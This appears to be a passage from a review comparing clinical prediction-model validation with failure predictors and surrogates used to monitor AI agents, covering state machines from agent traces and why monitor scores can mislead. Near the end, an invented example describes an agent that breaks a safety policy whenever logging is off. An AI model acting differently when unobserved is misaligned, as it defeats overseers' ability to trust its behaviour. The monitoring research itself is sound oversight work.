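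Version 2 clearly ranks patients better than version 1, which had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 when Wong and colleagues ran it in the background on the same patients. Most of version 2's alerts are still false, mainly because sepsis is rare. Local training also didn't make scores comparable between hospitals. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

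The figures in the table are per stay, and Tuttle and colleagues argue that this makes the model look better than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, their per-stay analysis took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, it took the highest score of the whole stay. This method relies on knowing when sepsis started, which a clinician can't know in advance, and it ignores any earlier false alerts for patients who later developed sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues then took the highest recent score at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they also muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones.

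Other teams found a smaller drop. When they scored each prediction separately, Wong and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. The lack of local training and the scoring method may each account for some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, which leaves out any accuracy the model gains from the fact that most sepsis appears soon after arrival. Anyone evaluating a monitor that scores an AI agent at every step also has to choose between counting runs and counting predictions.

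### Why accuracy changed from place to place

One cause is case mix, meaning the kinds of patients a hospital sees. In Wong and colleagues' study, version 2 did best (0.90 and 0.92) at the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals, and worst (0.82 and 0.85) at the two large referral centres, whose patients stay longer and tend to develop sepsis later. Case mix can also have a strong effect within one health system. Dutta and colleagues reported an overall AUROC of 0.89, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75. Telling patients who can go home from those who need admission is comparatively easy, like telling easy tasks from hard ones in Shi and Assunção's example, so the same model will look worse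 at a hospital with fewer easy cases.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how the outcome is defined. Epic's developers labelled patients as septic when the hospital had billed for sepsis, and Singh objected that hospitals and departments bill differently. He added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was of little use to doctors and patients. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same model and the same 198,494 encounters. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC was 0.94 by Medicare's definition, 0.89 by the one that researchers usually use (Sepsis-3) and 0.85 by the CDC's. If two hospitals defined sepsis differently, a reader could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference in the model.

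Hospitals also differ in how quickly their laboratories return results. Version 2 is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless the laboratory has returned a complete blood count, so Epic recommends ignoring those early scores. Wong and colleagues had to leave out 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan because sepsis had begun before there was a usable score. If those cases count as misses, the model's sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to 42%.

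The most awkward cause is that some inputs record what doctors already suspect. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and its developers dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model can do well on such data by detecting signs that a doctor is already worried, which doesn't help the doctor. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, and this and the change of definition together produced the fall to 0.63.

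Version 2 seems to depend less on such clues. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no fall in the AUROC for Sepsis-3 when they cut off the scores at the first antibiotic or culture order. However, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. Precision also rose, which suggests that this cutoff changed the mix of patients. Doctors' suspicion may therefore explain only part of the drop. A surrogate for an AI agent could acquire the same fault if its developers train it on traces in which an overseer has already stepped in.

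### Kidney-injury models in veterans' hospitals

A model's performance can also change over time within the same hospital system. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven regression and machine-learning models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, that begins during a hospital stay. They built the models from records of 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals across the country. They then tested all seven, unchanged, on admissions from each of the next nine years.

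All seven models maintained their discrimination, but their calibration worsened, and they came to predict more kidney injuries than occurred. The regressions' overprediction grew over the years. The neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random samples of the data, drifted least. Their overprediction stayed small, and their probabilities remained accurate for a larger share of admissions.

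Regression models do not always drift more than machine learning models. In a thesis on the same hospitals, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) also modelled death within 30 days of admission. A regression with an L2 penalty, which shrinks the weights towards zero to limit overfitting, drifted about as little as the random forest. Every method lost some calibration, and Davis recommends routine checks for all of them, with more frequent checks for regressions.

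A form of Bayes' theorem shows how calibration can decay while discrimination holds:

odds of injury for this patient = odds of injury in general × P(findings | injury) / P(findings | no injury)

Suppose kidney injury becomes rarer, but the patients who get it look the same as before, and so do the patients who don't. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) calls this label shift. Only the first term on the right changes, so every patient's odds fall by the same proportion. The patients' ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but all the old predictions are now too high. This is close to what happened in the veterans' hospitals, where overprediction grew as the rate of kidney injury declined.

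The same review uses the term "concept shift" for a change in the link between the findings and the outcome. For instance, if doctors start reserving a kidney-damaging drug for patients with healthy kidneys, a prescription for it no longer indicates the same risk. Such a change alters some patients' odds more than others', so it can also make a model worse at ranking patients by risk. In Davis and colleagues' data, the shift was too small to do that, but it coincided with the seven models drifting in different ways.

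*Validation is not enough* followed clinical AI systems after deployment and found that their calibration deteriorated while the AUROC stayed acceptable for long periods. A hospital that watches only the AUROC will therefore notice the problem late. The deterioration was more closely associated with missing inputs and delayed data than with changes in the patients. Dutta and colleagues report no drift in version 2 over five and a half months, but they tracked only the weekly AUROC and a related measure of ranking, neither of which measures calibration.

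Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that hospitals shouldn't assume language models will decay in the same way, because developers didn't train these models for one task in one population. That reasoning doesn't apply to behavioural surrogates, even if the agent is a language model, because developers fit the surrogate to recorded runs from a particular setting, as Epic and Davis fitted their models to particular patients.

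### Repairing a model that has drifted

*Learning from drops*, a review of cancer prediction from blood samples, lists the remedies in order of how much they change the model, and each works on the log-odds scale.

1. Update the intercept. The new log-odds are the old log-odds plus a constant, a. This corrects the average risk.
2. Update the intercept and the slope. The new log-odds are a + b × the old log-odds. A value of b below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, and a value above 1 spreads them out.
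3. Refit the model, estimating some or all of its weights again and perhaps adding new predictors.

To update the intercept, researchers fit a logistic regression to recent patients and include the old log-odds with a weight fixed at 1, as *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* describes. The constant is then the only thing left to estimate. A good approximation needs nothing more than a calculator. If the model predicts an average risk of 10% and the observed risk is 6%, then

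a ≈ ln(0.06 / 0.94) − ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.75 + 2.20 = −0.55

The exact correction is slightly larger when predictions vary between patients. Adding −0.55 to the log-odds multiplies everyone's odds by about 0.57. This lowers a predicted risk of 20% (odds of 0.25) to about 13% (odds of 0.14). If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, they would treat this patient before the correction but not after it.

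Updating only the intercept does not change the predictions of the miscalibrated surrogate described earlier, because its average prediction was already right. Setting the slope b to 0.53 and the intercept a to −0.62 moves its predictions of 5% and 60% to the observed 10% and 40%.

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* applied all three remedies to a model of heart and lung complications after lung surgery, which was poorly calibrated for patients in China. The intercept update lowered the constant from −2.465 to −3.119, roughly halving every patient's predicted odds. Updating the slope as well multiplied every weight by about 1.34, because the original predictions had been too close together. Refitting changed the weights individually, some by a lot. The weight for opening the chest went from 0.50 to −0.92, so it now lowered a patient's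 predicted risk instead of raising it. This reversal may reflect a difference in how surgeons at the new hospital choose patients, or it may be noise from a small sample. The AUROC was 0.694 before any update, 0.695 after either of the first two and 0.703 after the refit.

The smaller repairs are often enough. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a model for COVID-19 patients that lost its calibration during the pandemic. Its developers updated it whenever the calibration error over the latest 2,000 patients passed a limit. Changing only the intercept worked almost as well as changing both the intercept and the slope. Refitting needs more data because it estimates more numbers. It also produces what is effectively a new model, which goes back to the derivation stage described by Cowley and colleagues.

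Updating can also make a model worse when conditions are stable. In simulations with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that every updating method left the model slightly worse calibrated than no updating, presumably because the updates fitted random variation. When the event rate fell steadily, the calibration of the model without updates worsened at each step. Davis and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to respond to periods of rapid drift and not to rely only on an annual or twice-yearly schedule.

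### How a model in use distorts its own monitoring

Davis and colleagues worked with old records, so no doctor had acted on their predictions. Once doctors act on a model's predictions, their decisions change the outcomes that the hospital later uses to check the model.

Suppose half of a ward's patients have a 40% risk of getting dangerously ill, the other half have a 10% risk, and the model identifies the two groups perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.70. Doctors then start giving the high-risk group a treatment that cuts their risk to 20%. Bad outcomes fall from 25% of patients to 15%. But the model now seems to overpredict the high-risk group's risk by a factor of two, and its AUROC has dropped to 0.60.

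A monitoring team that didn't know about the treatment would probably recalibrate the model, which would then give these patients a risk of 20%. If the threshold for treatment were 30%, doctors would stop treating them and their risk would go back to 40%.

A harmful model can appear to be improving. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. It decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones.

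In an invented example, half the patients have slow tumours, half have fast ones, and everyone initially gets radiotherapy. Six-month survival is 60% in the slow group, where the treatment has no effect, and 40% in the fast group, where it adds 20 percentage points. When the centre acts on the model's predictions and withholds radiotherapy from the fast group, survival in that group falls to 20%. Average survival falls from 50% to 40%, but the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because losing the treatment made more of the patients with a poor predicted outcome die within six months.

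Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUROC means in each situation. They used a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, in which either everyone or no one got the treatment before the model was introduced.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Before the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do badly | Nobody treated | Harm | Benefit |
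| Patients likely to do badly | Everybody treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Nobody treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Everybody treated | Harm | Benefit |

The ward is in the first row and the cancer centre in the last. In simulations that didn't assume unusual treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1. Real hospitals rarely treat everybody or nobody, so the table can't be used to diagnose a particular model. It does show that a model can have a high AUROC after deployment and still be harmful, although a high AUROC is usually taken to mean that all is well.

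They also proved that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Such a model has been useless for deciding treatment, although it could still help a patient plan. In both examples above, checking calibration would have shown that something had happened, since the predicted figure was 40% and the observed one 20%. It would not have shown the cause, because models can also overpredict when nobody is using them, as Davis and colleagues' did.

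Another problem with the Epic model is that an alert can help create the diagnosis that makes it count as correct. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if somebody orders a culture and gives at least two doses of antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to do both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. But recorded sepsis didn't become more common after the switch to version 2, and all four health systems had already been getting alerts from version 1. The silent tests are also reassuring, because their AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86 fall within Wong and colleagues' range even though no clinician saw the scores. Wong and colleagues would have preferred a silent test too, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

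Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, like the one for the Canadian C-Spine Rule. Comparing a hospital before and after it adopts a model gives weaker evidence because other things change too. Overseers of AI agents could get similar evidence more easily by ignoring a random share of alarms and letting those runs finish.

### Broad external validation or repeated local validation

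Such large variation in performance between hospitals and over time may limit what a study done elsewhere can tell a hospital. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that such studies tell hospitals too little. Researchers tend to choose external data because it is available, and it may not resemble the patients on whom a given hospital will use the model. A model that succeeds on one or two such datasets then gains a reputation for working everywhere.

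Their best argument is that a model shouldn't be expected to transfer between hospitals if its inputs describe how a hospital operates as well as how ill its patients are. Patients, care and records differ so much between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai that, they write, one would have to wonder how a predictor of readmissions could work equally well in all three. They want each hospital to test a model on its own past records, run it in silent mode, tune it on the results, and repeat the test for as long as the model is in use. They see Epic's decision to let hospitals train version 2 themselves as an implicit admission that they are right.

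Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) also note in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so no study can certify a model permanently. But they conclude that promising models need more and better validation studies, in enough places to show how much performance varies, along with monitoring and updating.

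Experience with the Epic model provides good arguments for that position. A study of several hospitals can show that a model does worse at referral centres, which no single hospital could discover from its own data. Outsiders also have less reason to judge a model favourably, and they measured 0.63 where the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. One independent study in 2018 could have warned hundreds of hospitals, many of which had no means of running their own. Small hospitals also have too few cases for frequent testing. The two smallest in Dutta and colleagues' study, both critical access hospitals, had 102 cases of sepsis between them in five and a half months by the Sepsis-3 definition, and only 19 by Medicare's. Ban and colleagues found that validation studies with fewer than 100 cases tend to exaggerate accuracy, so a small hospital that retested every few months would mostly be measuring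 noise.

The success of version 2 is limited evidence for local training, because Epic changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis at the same time. Wong and colleagues say they can't tell how the model would have done without local training. Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals used version 2 without local training and got 0.86 per stay, in the middle of the range for the hospitals that had trained it. The hospitals differ, so this comparison is rough, but better labels and inputs may have contributed more than local training did.

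Youssef and colleagues are right that a hospital should test a model on its own patients before switching it on, and the gap between thresholds of 14 and 37 is enough to justify this. But they go too far in proposing that local tests replace external validation. A hospital can use broad studies to judge whether a model is worth installing and where it is likely to perform poorly, then use a silent local test to set the threshold and check whether its data arrive in time. Overseers of an AI agent would have to repeat the local test whenever the developer changes the underlying model, though agent runs are much easier to collect than cases of sepsis.

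Youssef and colleagues also expect local validation to show whether a model is useful. A silent test can't show this because nobody acts on the scores. Repeated accuracy checks on a live model have the defect that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe. A hospital still needs an impact analysis to find out whether patients do better.

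## State machines derived from the traces of AI agents

*Automata from Agent Traces* (August 2026) presents state machines that forecast an agent's next steps and whether it will fail. They are simple enough to build by hand. Most of their tests go no further than internal validation, and two later papers question whether failure scores of this kind measure what an overseer needs to know.

### From traces to a machine

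The construction has four steps.

1. Label every step. A fixed rule turns each message in a trace into a symbol, according to the tool it calls or the kind of command it contains. For SWE-agent, an agent that fixes software faults, the rule sorts 175 commands into seven groups such as search, edit and execute. Separating types of message as well gives 24 symbols.
2. Arrange the runs in a tree. Runs that begin with the same symbols share a branch until they differ.
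3. Merge all the points in the tree that follow the same symbol. In the run "search, edit, search, execute", the two searches become one state, which creates a loop from search to edit and back.
4. Delete any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The resulting state machine has one state for each symbol plus a starting state. On twelve public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states, and each took less than a second to build.

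A state records only the latest step, so an agent on its first search and an agent on its tenth are in the same state. The machine is in effect a table of how often one kind of step follows another. Keeping more history can make forecasts worse. RPNI, an older algorithm that keeps much more of it, produced 59,510 states from the SWE-agent traces. Runs visited most of these states too rarely for their probabilities to be reliable, and RPNI predicted the next step less accurately than a model that ignored the order of steps.

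### Scoring one run by hand

Suppose 40 recorded runs of a coding agent contain only three symbols, and every run starts with a search and ends with an execution. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The machine might look like this:

```
start --0.95--> search --0.50--> edit --0.50--> execute
                 ^  ^             | ^            |   |
                 |  +----0.44-----+ +----0.50----+   |
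                 +---------------0.40----------------+

Repeats: search 0.25, edit 0.06, execute 0.10
Search straight to execute: 0.25
```

The probability of each transition is (times seen + 1) / (departures from the state + number of symbols). The agent left the edit state 157 times, 9 of them for another edit, so the probability of a repeated edit is (9 + 1) / (157 + 3) = 0.0625. Adding 1 to each count gives transitions missing from the records a probability above zero.

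The surprise of a step is −log₂ of its probability, measured in bits. A step with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 has a surprise of 4. Here is the score for the run "search, edit, edit, edit, execute":

| Transition | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| start → search | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| search → edit | 0.50 | 1 |
| edit → edit | 0.0625 | 4 |
| edit → edit | 0.0625 | 4 |
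| edit → execute | 0.50 | 1 |

The total is 10.07 bits, or about 2.0 per step. A more ordinary run of the same length, "search, edit, execute, edit, execute", averages 0.8.

The actual failure score combines several such measures, including the average surprise, the largest surprise and the share of steps that are highly surprising. For each state, it also uses how often the run visited it, how long the messages were and how many errors occurred. A gradient-boosted tree model, the same type as version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, learns from past runs how to weigh these inputs.

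The extra details matter because unusual runs aren't necessarily bad. Average surprise alone had an AUROC of 0.45 on the SWE-agent traces, slightly worse than guessing. More than four in five of those runs failed, so the usual path through the state machine may often have led to failure. In a simpler version of the predictor, the strongest sign of success was that the agent had reached the point of submitting its work, which an overseer can't observe until the run is nearly over.

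### What the tests covered

The researchers shuffled the runs in each dataset, built the machine from 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. Across the nine datasets with usable records of success and failure, the AUROC ranged from 0.70 on SWE-smith, a synthetic coding dataset, to 0.94 on telecom customer service. They left out a tenth dataset, on which the predictor scored 1.0, because the last symbol of each run recorded whether the agent had completed the task.

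The main baseline for next-step prediction was Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts common sequences of steps from successful runs. The researchers gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, the start of a run along with either those sequences or the state machine's probabilities, and asked it to predict the next step. The model did better with the machine's probabilities on all eight datasets, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points.

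The results are weaker in simpler comparisons. Without a language model, the machine's top guess was right on 65.7% of SWE-agent steps, compared with 49.1% for always guessing the most common step. But a small neural network that could see up to 50 earlier steps was right on 85.0%. On Mind2Web, a web-browsing dataset, the machine and the constant guess both scored 80.2%, so the machine's high score there isn't evidence of fidelity. Its 100% score on SWE-smith is hard to believe, because the researchers estimate that knowing the previous step leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty about the next one in that dataset, and the neural network scored only 85.8%.

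The best-known result concerns four chat models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) that worked on the same simulated customer-service tasks. One machine built from the runs of all four had a fit of 1.000 on each. Fit is the share of a run's steps that the machine can follow before it reaches a transition it doesn't contain. The researchers conclude that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behaviour more than the language model does. But the machine was built using runs from every model it was tested on, and a high fit is easy to get. A machine with only two symbols also fitted the SWE-agent runs perfectly, and fit alone predicted failure no better than chance.

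Building the machine from one model's runs and testing it on another's is more informative. The machine could still follow 96% to 99% of the steps, on average, in each of the three customer-service areas. The failure predictor transferred less well. Its mean AUROC fell from 0.88 on the model that supplied its training runs to 0.79 on the others, and the AUROC for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.54 to 0.99.

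In medical terms, these tests belong to the following stages.

| Test | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing how to present the machine to GPT-4.1-mini, on retail tasks | 65.1% of next steps right, against 52.9% for the baseline | Derivation |
| Next steps on the other seven datasets | 0.8 to 25.3 points above the baseline | Internal validation |
| Failure in held-out runs, nine datasets | AUROC 0.70 to 0.94 | Internal validation |
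| Fit of one machine built from four chat models | 1.000 on each model | Internal validation |
| Failure predictor moved from one chat model to another | Mean AUROC 0.79, down from 0.88 | External for the model, but not for the tasks |
| Failure predictor moved between two coding datasets | AUROC 0.65 and 0.72, down from 0.68 and 0.78 | External validation |

The retail result counts as derivation because the researchers tried four formats on those tasks and kept the only one that beat the baseline. In the last row, simple statistics about each run transferred better than the state machine did in one of the two directions (0.68 against 0.65).

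They also simulated a monitor that raises an alarm when a run keeps returning to the same few states. On SWE-agent, it caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. However, 84.3% of all runs failed. Together, these three figures imply that the monitor flagged nearly every run, including about 84% of the successful ones.

### Recognising a hard task

Because the researchers shuffled runs rather than tasks, attempts at the same task could end up in both the training data and the test data. A predictor could then score well just by separating hard tasks from easy ones, the problem described earlier. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (October 2026) gives an example with two tasks from Django, a tool for building websites. An agent attempted each task ten times. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor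 could ignore what happens in a run and give it the failure rate of its task, which is 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second.

The AUROC compares the ten failed runs with the ten successful ones, which makes 100 pairs.

- In 81 pairs, the failed run is from the hard task and the successful run from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 1 pair it is the other way round, and the predictor is wrong.
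- In 18 pairs both runs are attempts at the same task. Their scores are equal, and a tie counts as half.

The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. The within-task AUROC, which uses only the 18 pairs from the same task, is 0.50. Comparing attempts by the same agent at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, which is the same for both attempts.

In a real benchmark, the ordinary or "pooled" AUROC contains almost no information about individual attempts, because very few of the pairs it compares come from the same task. Same-task pairs make up 18% of the total with two tasks, but at most 0.07% in the study's main datasets, which have between 134 and 6,306 tasks.

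The study tested several kinds of predictor. In the table below, the SWE-agent data consist of 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models, and the SWE-rebench data consist of 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B. EarlyEval is a published system for predicting outcomes early.

| Predictor | Data | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task failure rate only | SWE-agent | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| State machine, after 1 turn | SWE-agent | 0.57 | 0.51 |
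| Text and behaviour, after 2 turns | SWE-agent | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Text and behaviour, after 20 turns | SWE-agent | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Behaviour, after 2 to 20 turns | SWE-rebench | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| EarlyEval, before the agent acts | SWE-rebench | up to 0.72 | 0.50 |
| EarlyEval, at the end of the run | SWE-rebench | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

Predictors that read the language model's internal activity did no better early in a run, averaging 0.51 within tasks.

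The state machine in the table is a reconstruction, since the original code was unavailable. It is probably a faithful copy, because it reached a pooled AUROC of 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the published 0.799. But the study doesn't report a within-task figure for the machine on complete runs, and testing it after one turn is harsh. In the failed coding runs described at the start, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, so there may be nothing to detect after a single turn. The published score is now much weaker evidence that the machine can identify a failing attempt, but nobody has shown that it can't.

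Task difficulty may not explain the state machine's AUROC of 0.94 on telecom tasks either. The study scored each customer-service run by how the same agent had done on its other attempts at the same task. Across 18 combinations of agent and task area, this score reached AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.90, all below the state machine's 0.94. But each score used only three other attempts, which give a noisy measure of difficulty, and a score based on the true failure rates could also do better.

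For early warning, *Automata from Agent Traces* reports an AUROC of 0.66 after 25% of a SWE-agent run and 0.73 after 50%, but nobody watching a live run knows when it is 25% complete. Knowing where that point falls also reveals how long the run will last, and long runs fail more often in these data. When the later study tested its copy of the machine, the AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% point and 0.57 at a fixed number of turns, with about the same amount of the run visible. The final length of the run alone gave 0.61.

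Failing runs may still be detectable. On the SWE-agent data, the within-task AUROC rose as runs went on. It also rose among a fixed set of runs that all lasted at least ten turns, so the improvement did not come from short runs dropping out. Failures by weaker models were also easier to detect. Across 17 models in a third dataset, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than strength, but if the pattern holds, a surrogate could become less useful each time the developer improves the agent. Even a good within-task score may not lead to better results.

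### Recognising the model

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (November 2026) adds a third explanation for a good score. Shi and Assunção trained predictors on the words in each trace and did not test the state machine. Most of the predictors used logistic regression, and a few were adapted from a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each of the seven models that produced the traces had attempted each task once, so two runs of the same task always came from different models.

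When only runs of the same task were compared, the earlier score based only on task difficulty necessarily fell from 0.92 to 0.50. The word-based predictors fell only slightly, from about 0.63 to 0.61. This does not show that they had learned something about the run, because a score based only on each model's overall failure rate reached 0.72 in the same comparison.

Shi and Assunção then separated the pairs by which model had failed. The predictors scored about 0.68 when only the weaker model failed, but about 0.42, worse than chance, when only the stronger one failed. A predictor that detected trouble in the run should do well in both cases. These predictors had apparently learned to recognise the models by their style and ranked them by ability. Adding a predictor's score to what was already known about the task and the model barely changed the pooled AUROC.

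In a smaller set of repeated runs by two older Llama models, differences between tasks accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between attempts by the same model at the same task accounted for 42%. An overseer who could predict even part of that 42% would know which attempts to restart, but the predictors in this study could not predict any of it.

### States grouped by risk

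A machine whose states record only the latest step puts runs with very different prospects in the same state. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, group histories by how often they end in failure. They first train a neural network to predict failure, and in the process it learns to sort steps into 16 or 32 types. They then build a tree from the sequences of types. Two points in the tree, with failure rates r₁ and r₂ from n₁ and n₂ examples, can merge if

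|r₁ − r₂| ≤ 1.36 × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

and if the same holds after every next step that the two have in common. With 400 examples of each, the method treats failure rates up to 13.6 percentage points apart as compatible. With 10,000 of each, the limit is 2.7 points, so more data lets the machine make finer distinctions.

The machines had between 5 and 32 states on average, depending on the benchmark and how far ahead they had to predict. Their AUPRC was 90.9% of the neural network's. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against sensitivity (the share of failures that are caught).

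That figure can understate how much accuracy the simplification loses in practice. Huang and colleagues compared how well the machine and the network warned of failure within the next three steps on one benchmark, SkillsBench. The machine's AUPRC was 0.51, against the network's 0.59. But with thresholds set to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs, the network caught 74% of failures and the machine 39%. A machine with ten states can give only ten different risk scores, so a threshold has to flag everything in a state or nothing in it.

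Huang and colleagues split their data more carefully than the first machine's developers did, using separate runs to fit the model, choose the version, set thresholds and do the final testing. But every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, and the network reads the text of each step, so it could learn to recognise hard tasks. They acknowledge that they have not measured performance on new tasks or new agents, so this is still internal validation.

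### A purchasing process tested on later cases

All of these tests mixed earlier and later runs, but *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, March 2026) separated them. It used a multinational company's purchasing records, in which people and ordinary software had taken 251,734 cases from order to payment. The paper used a Markov model, which, like the state machine, predicts the next step from the current state alone. It built the model from the first 80% of cases to finish and tested it on the 50,347 that finished later.

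Besides the latest activity, their states record the type of item, whether the company checks the invoice against a goods receipt, the value of the purchase, and whether a person or software acted. This increases the number of states from 42 to 668 and leaves fewer examples per state. In the full records, the share of steps belonging to a combination of state and next action with fewer than 1,000 examples rises from 3% with activities alone to 12.5% with the detailed states.

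Pal and Bhattacharya then simulated an agent that follows the model. The agent hands a step to a person if the state has fewer than 50 past examples, if the value at stake is high, or if the next action is too uncertain. Otherwise it takes the most common past action in that state. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the next action, its average surprise in bits.

With a limit of 2 bits, the model predicted that the agent would be right on 67.5% of the steps it took itself, but on the later cases the agent was right on 63.7%. The gap averaged 3.4 points across limits from 1 to 3 bits and never exceeded 4. The prediction was slightly too high in all three settings reported in detail. Some overestimation is normal when a model picks the action that looked best in its training data, but the purchasing process may also have changed.

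The model erred in the other direction on whole cases, predicting that 40.4% would finish without a mistake by the agent when 49.6% did. It multiplied the probabilities for the individual steps together, as if the steps were independent. At 67.5% per step, that gives a five-step run only a 14% chance of being entirely right. In practice, a routine purchase tends to stay routine, so correct steps cluster in the same cases. An overseer who decides whether to let whole runs proceed therefore needs a test on whole runs, even if the step forecasts are good.

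By the definitions used for clinical rules, testing a fixed model on later cases from the same company is narrow external validation. The evidence is weaker for AI agents because the test used a simulated agent instead of an AI agent. The simulation can show how often past practice predicts later practice, where the records are too sparse to rely on, and how much work people would have to do. At the 2-bit limit, the simulated agent handed 2.26 steps per case to people, and only 16.1% of cases finished with no handover and no mistake.

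The test can't show whether an action was good. Pal and Bhattacharya counted a step as right if it matched the next entry in the records, but a different action might have worked equally well, and the recorded one might have been a mistake. They also counted every step handed to a person as correct. After each mismatch, the test put the simulated agent back on the path that the real case had taken, so it was not a closed loop. A real agent that paid the wrong invoice would have to deal with the consequences, and the purchasing records contain no information about how well it would do so.

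## Surrogates that match a model's answers but not its reasons

A surrogate can predict nearly all of an agent's recorded behaviour and still be wrong about what causes it, because several possible causes tend to occur together in ordinary use.

Suppose an agent breaks a safety policy whenever logging is off. A developer who doesn't know this builds a surrogate from 1,000 recorded runs, and it predicts a violation whenever human oversight is low. The company usually relaxes both settings at once, so the runs look like this (the numbers are invented):

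| Oversight | Logging | Runs | What the agent does | What the surrogate predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | On | 490 | Complies | Complies |
| Low | Off | 490 | Breaks the policy | Breaks the policy |
| High | Off | 10 | Breaks the policy | Complies |
| Low | On | 10 | Complies | Breaks the policy |

The surrogate is right on 980 of 1,000 runs, a fidelity of 98%. Testing it on next month's runs would give about the same figure, because high oversight and logging would still be correlated. Then the company puts every run under high oversight but leaves logging off for half of them. The surrogate predicts no violations, but the agent breaks the policy in half its runs.

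Only one ordinary run in 50 distinguishes the two rules, but a developer can tell them apart with a single test, by taking a run in which oversight was low and logging was off, switching logging on, and running the agent again. Developers can do this because they can edit most of an agent's inputs, whereas doctors can't change a patient's age to check a rule about its effect. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a claim about a model's reasons directly verifiable if running the model on a particular input settles whether the claim is true. By that standard, a surrogate's account of an agent's reasons is a hypothesis until someone runs the agent on such an input.

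*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets four conditions for accepting a simple rule as a faithful surrogate for a network. On ordinary data, the rule's probabilities must correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more, its accuracy must be within 3 percentage points of the network's, and its answers must agree with the network's at a kappa of at least 0.8. The rule must also still match the network after researchers alter the network so that only the components named in the rule work. The surrogate in the logging example has a kappa of 0.96, but it would fail if someone changed one setting without the other.

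### Rules hidden in 720 small models

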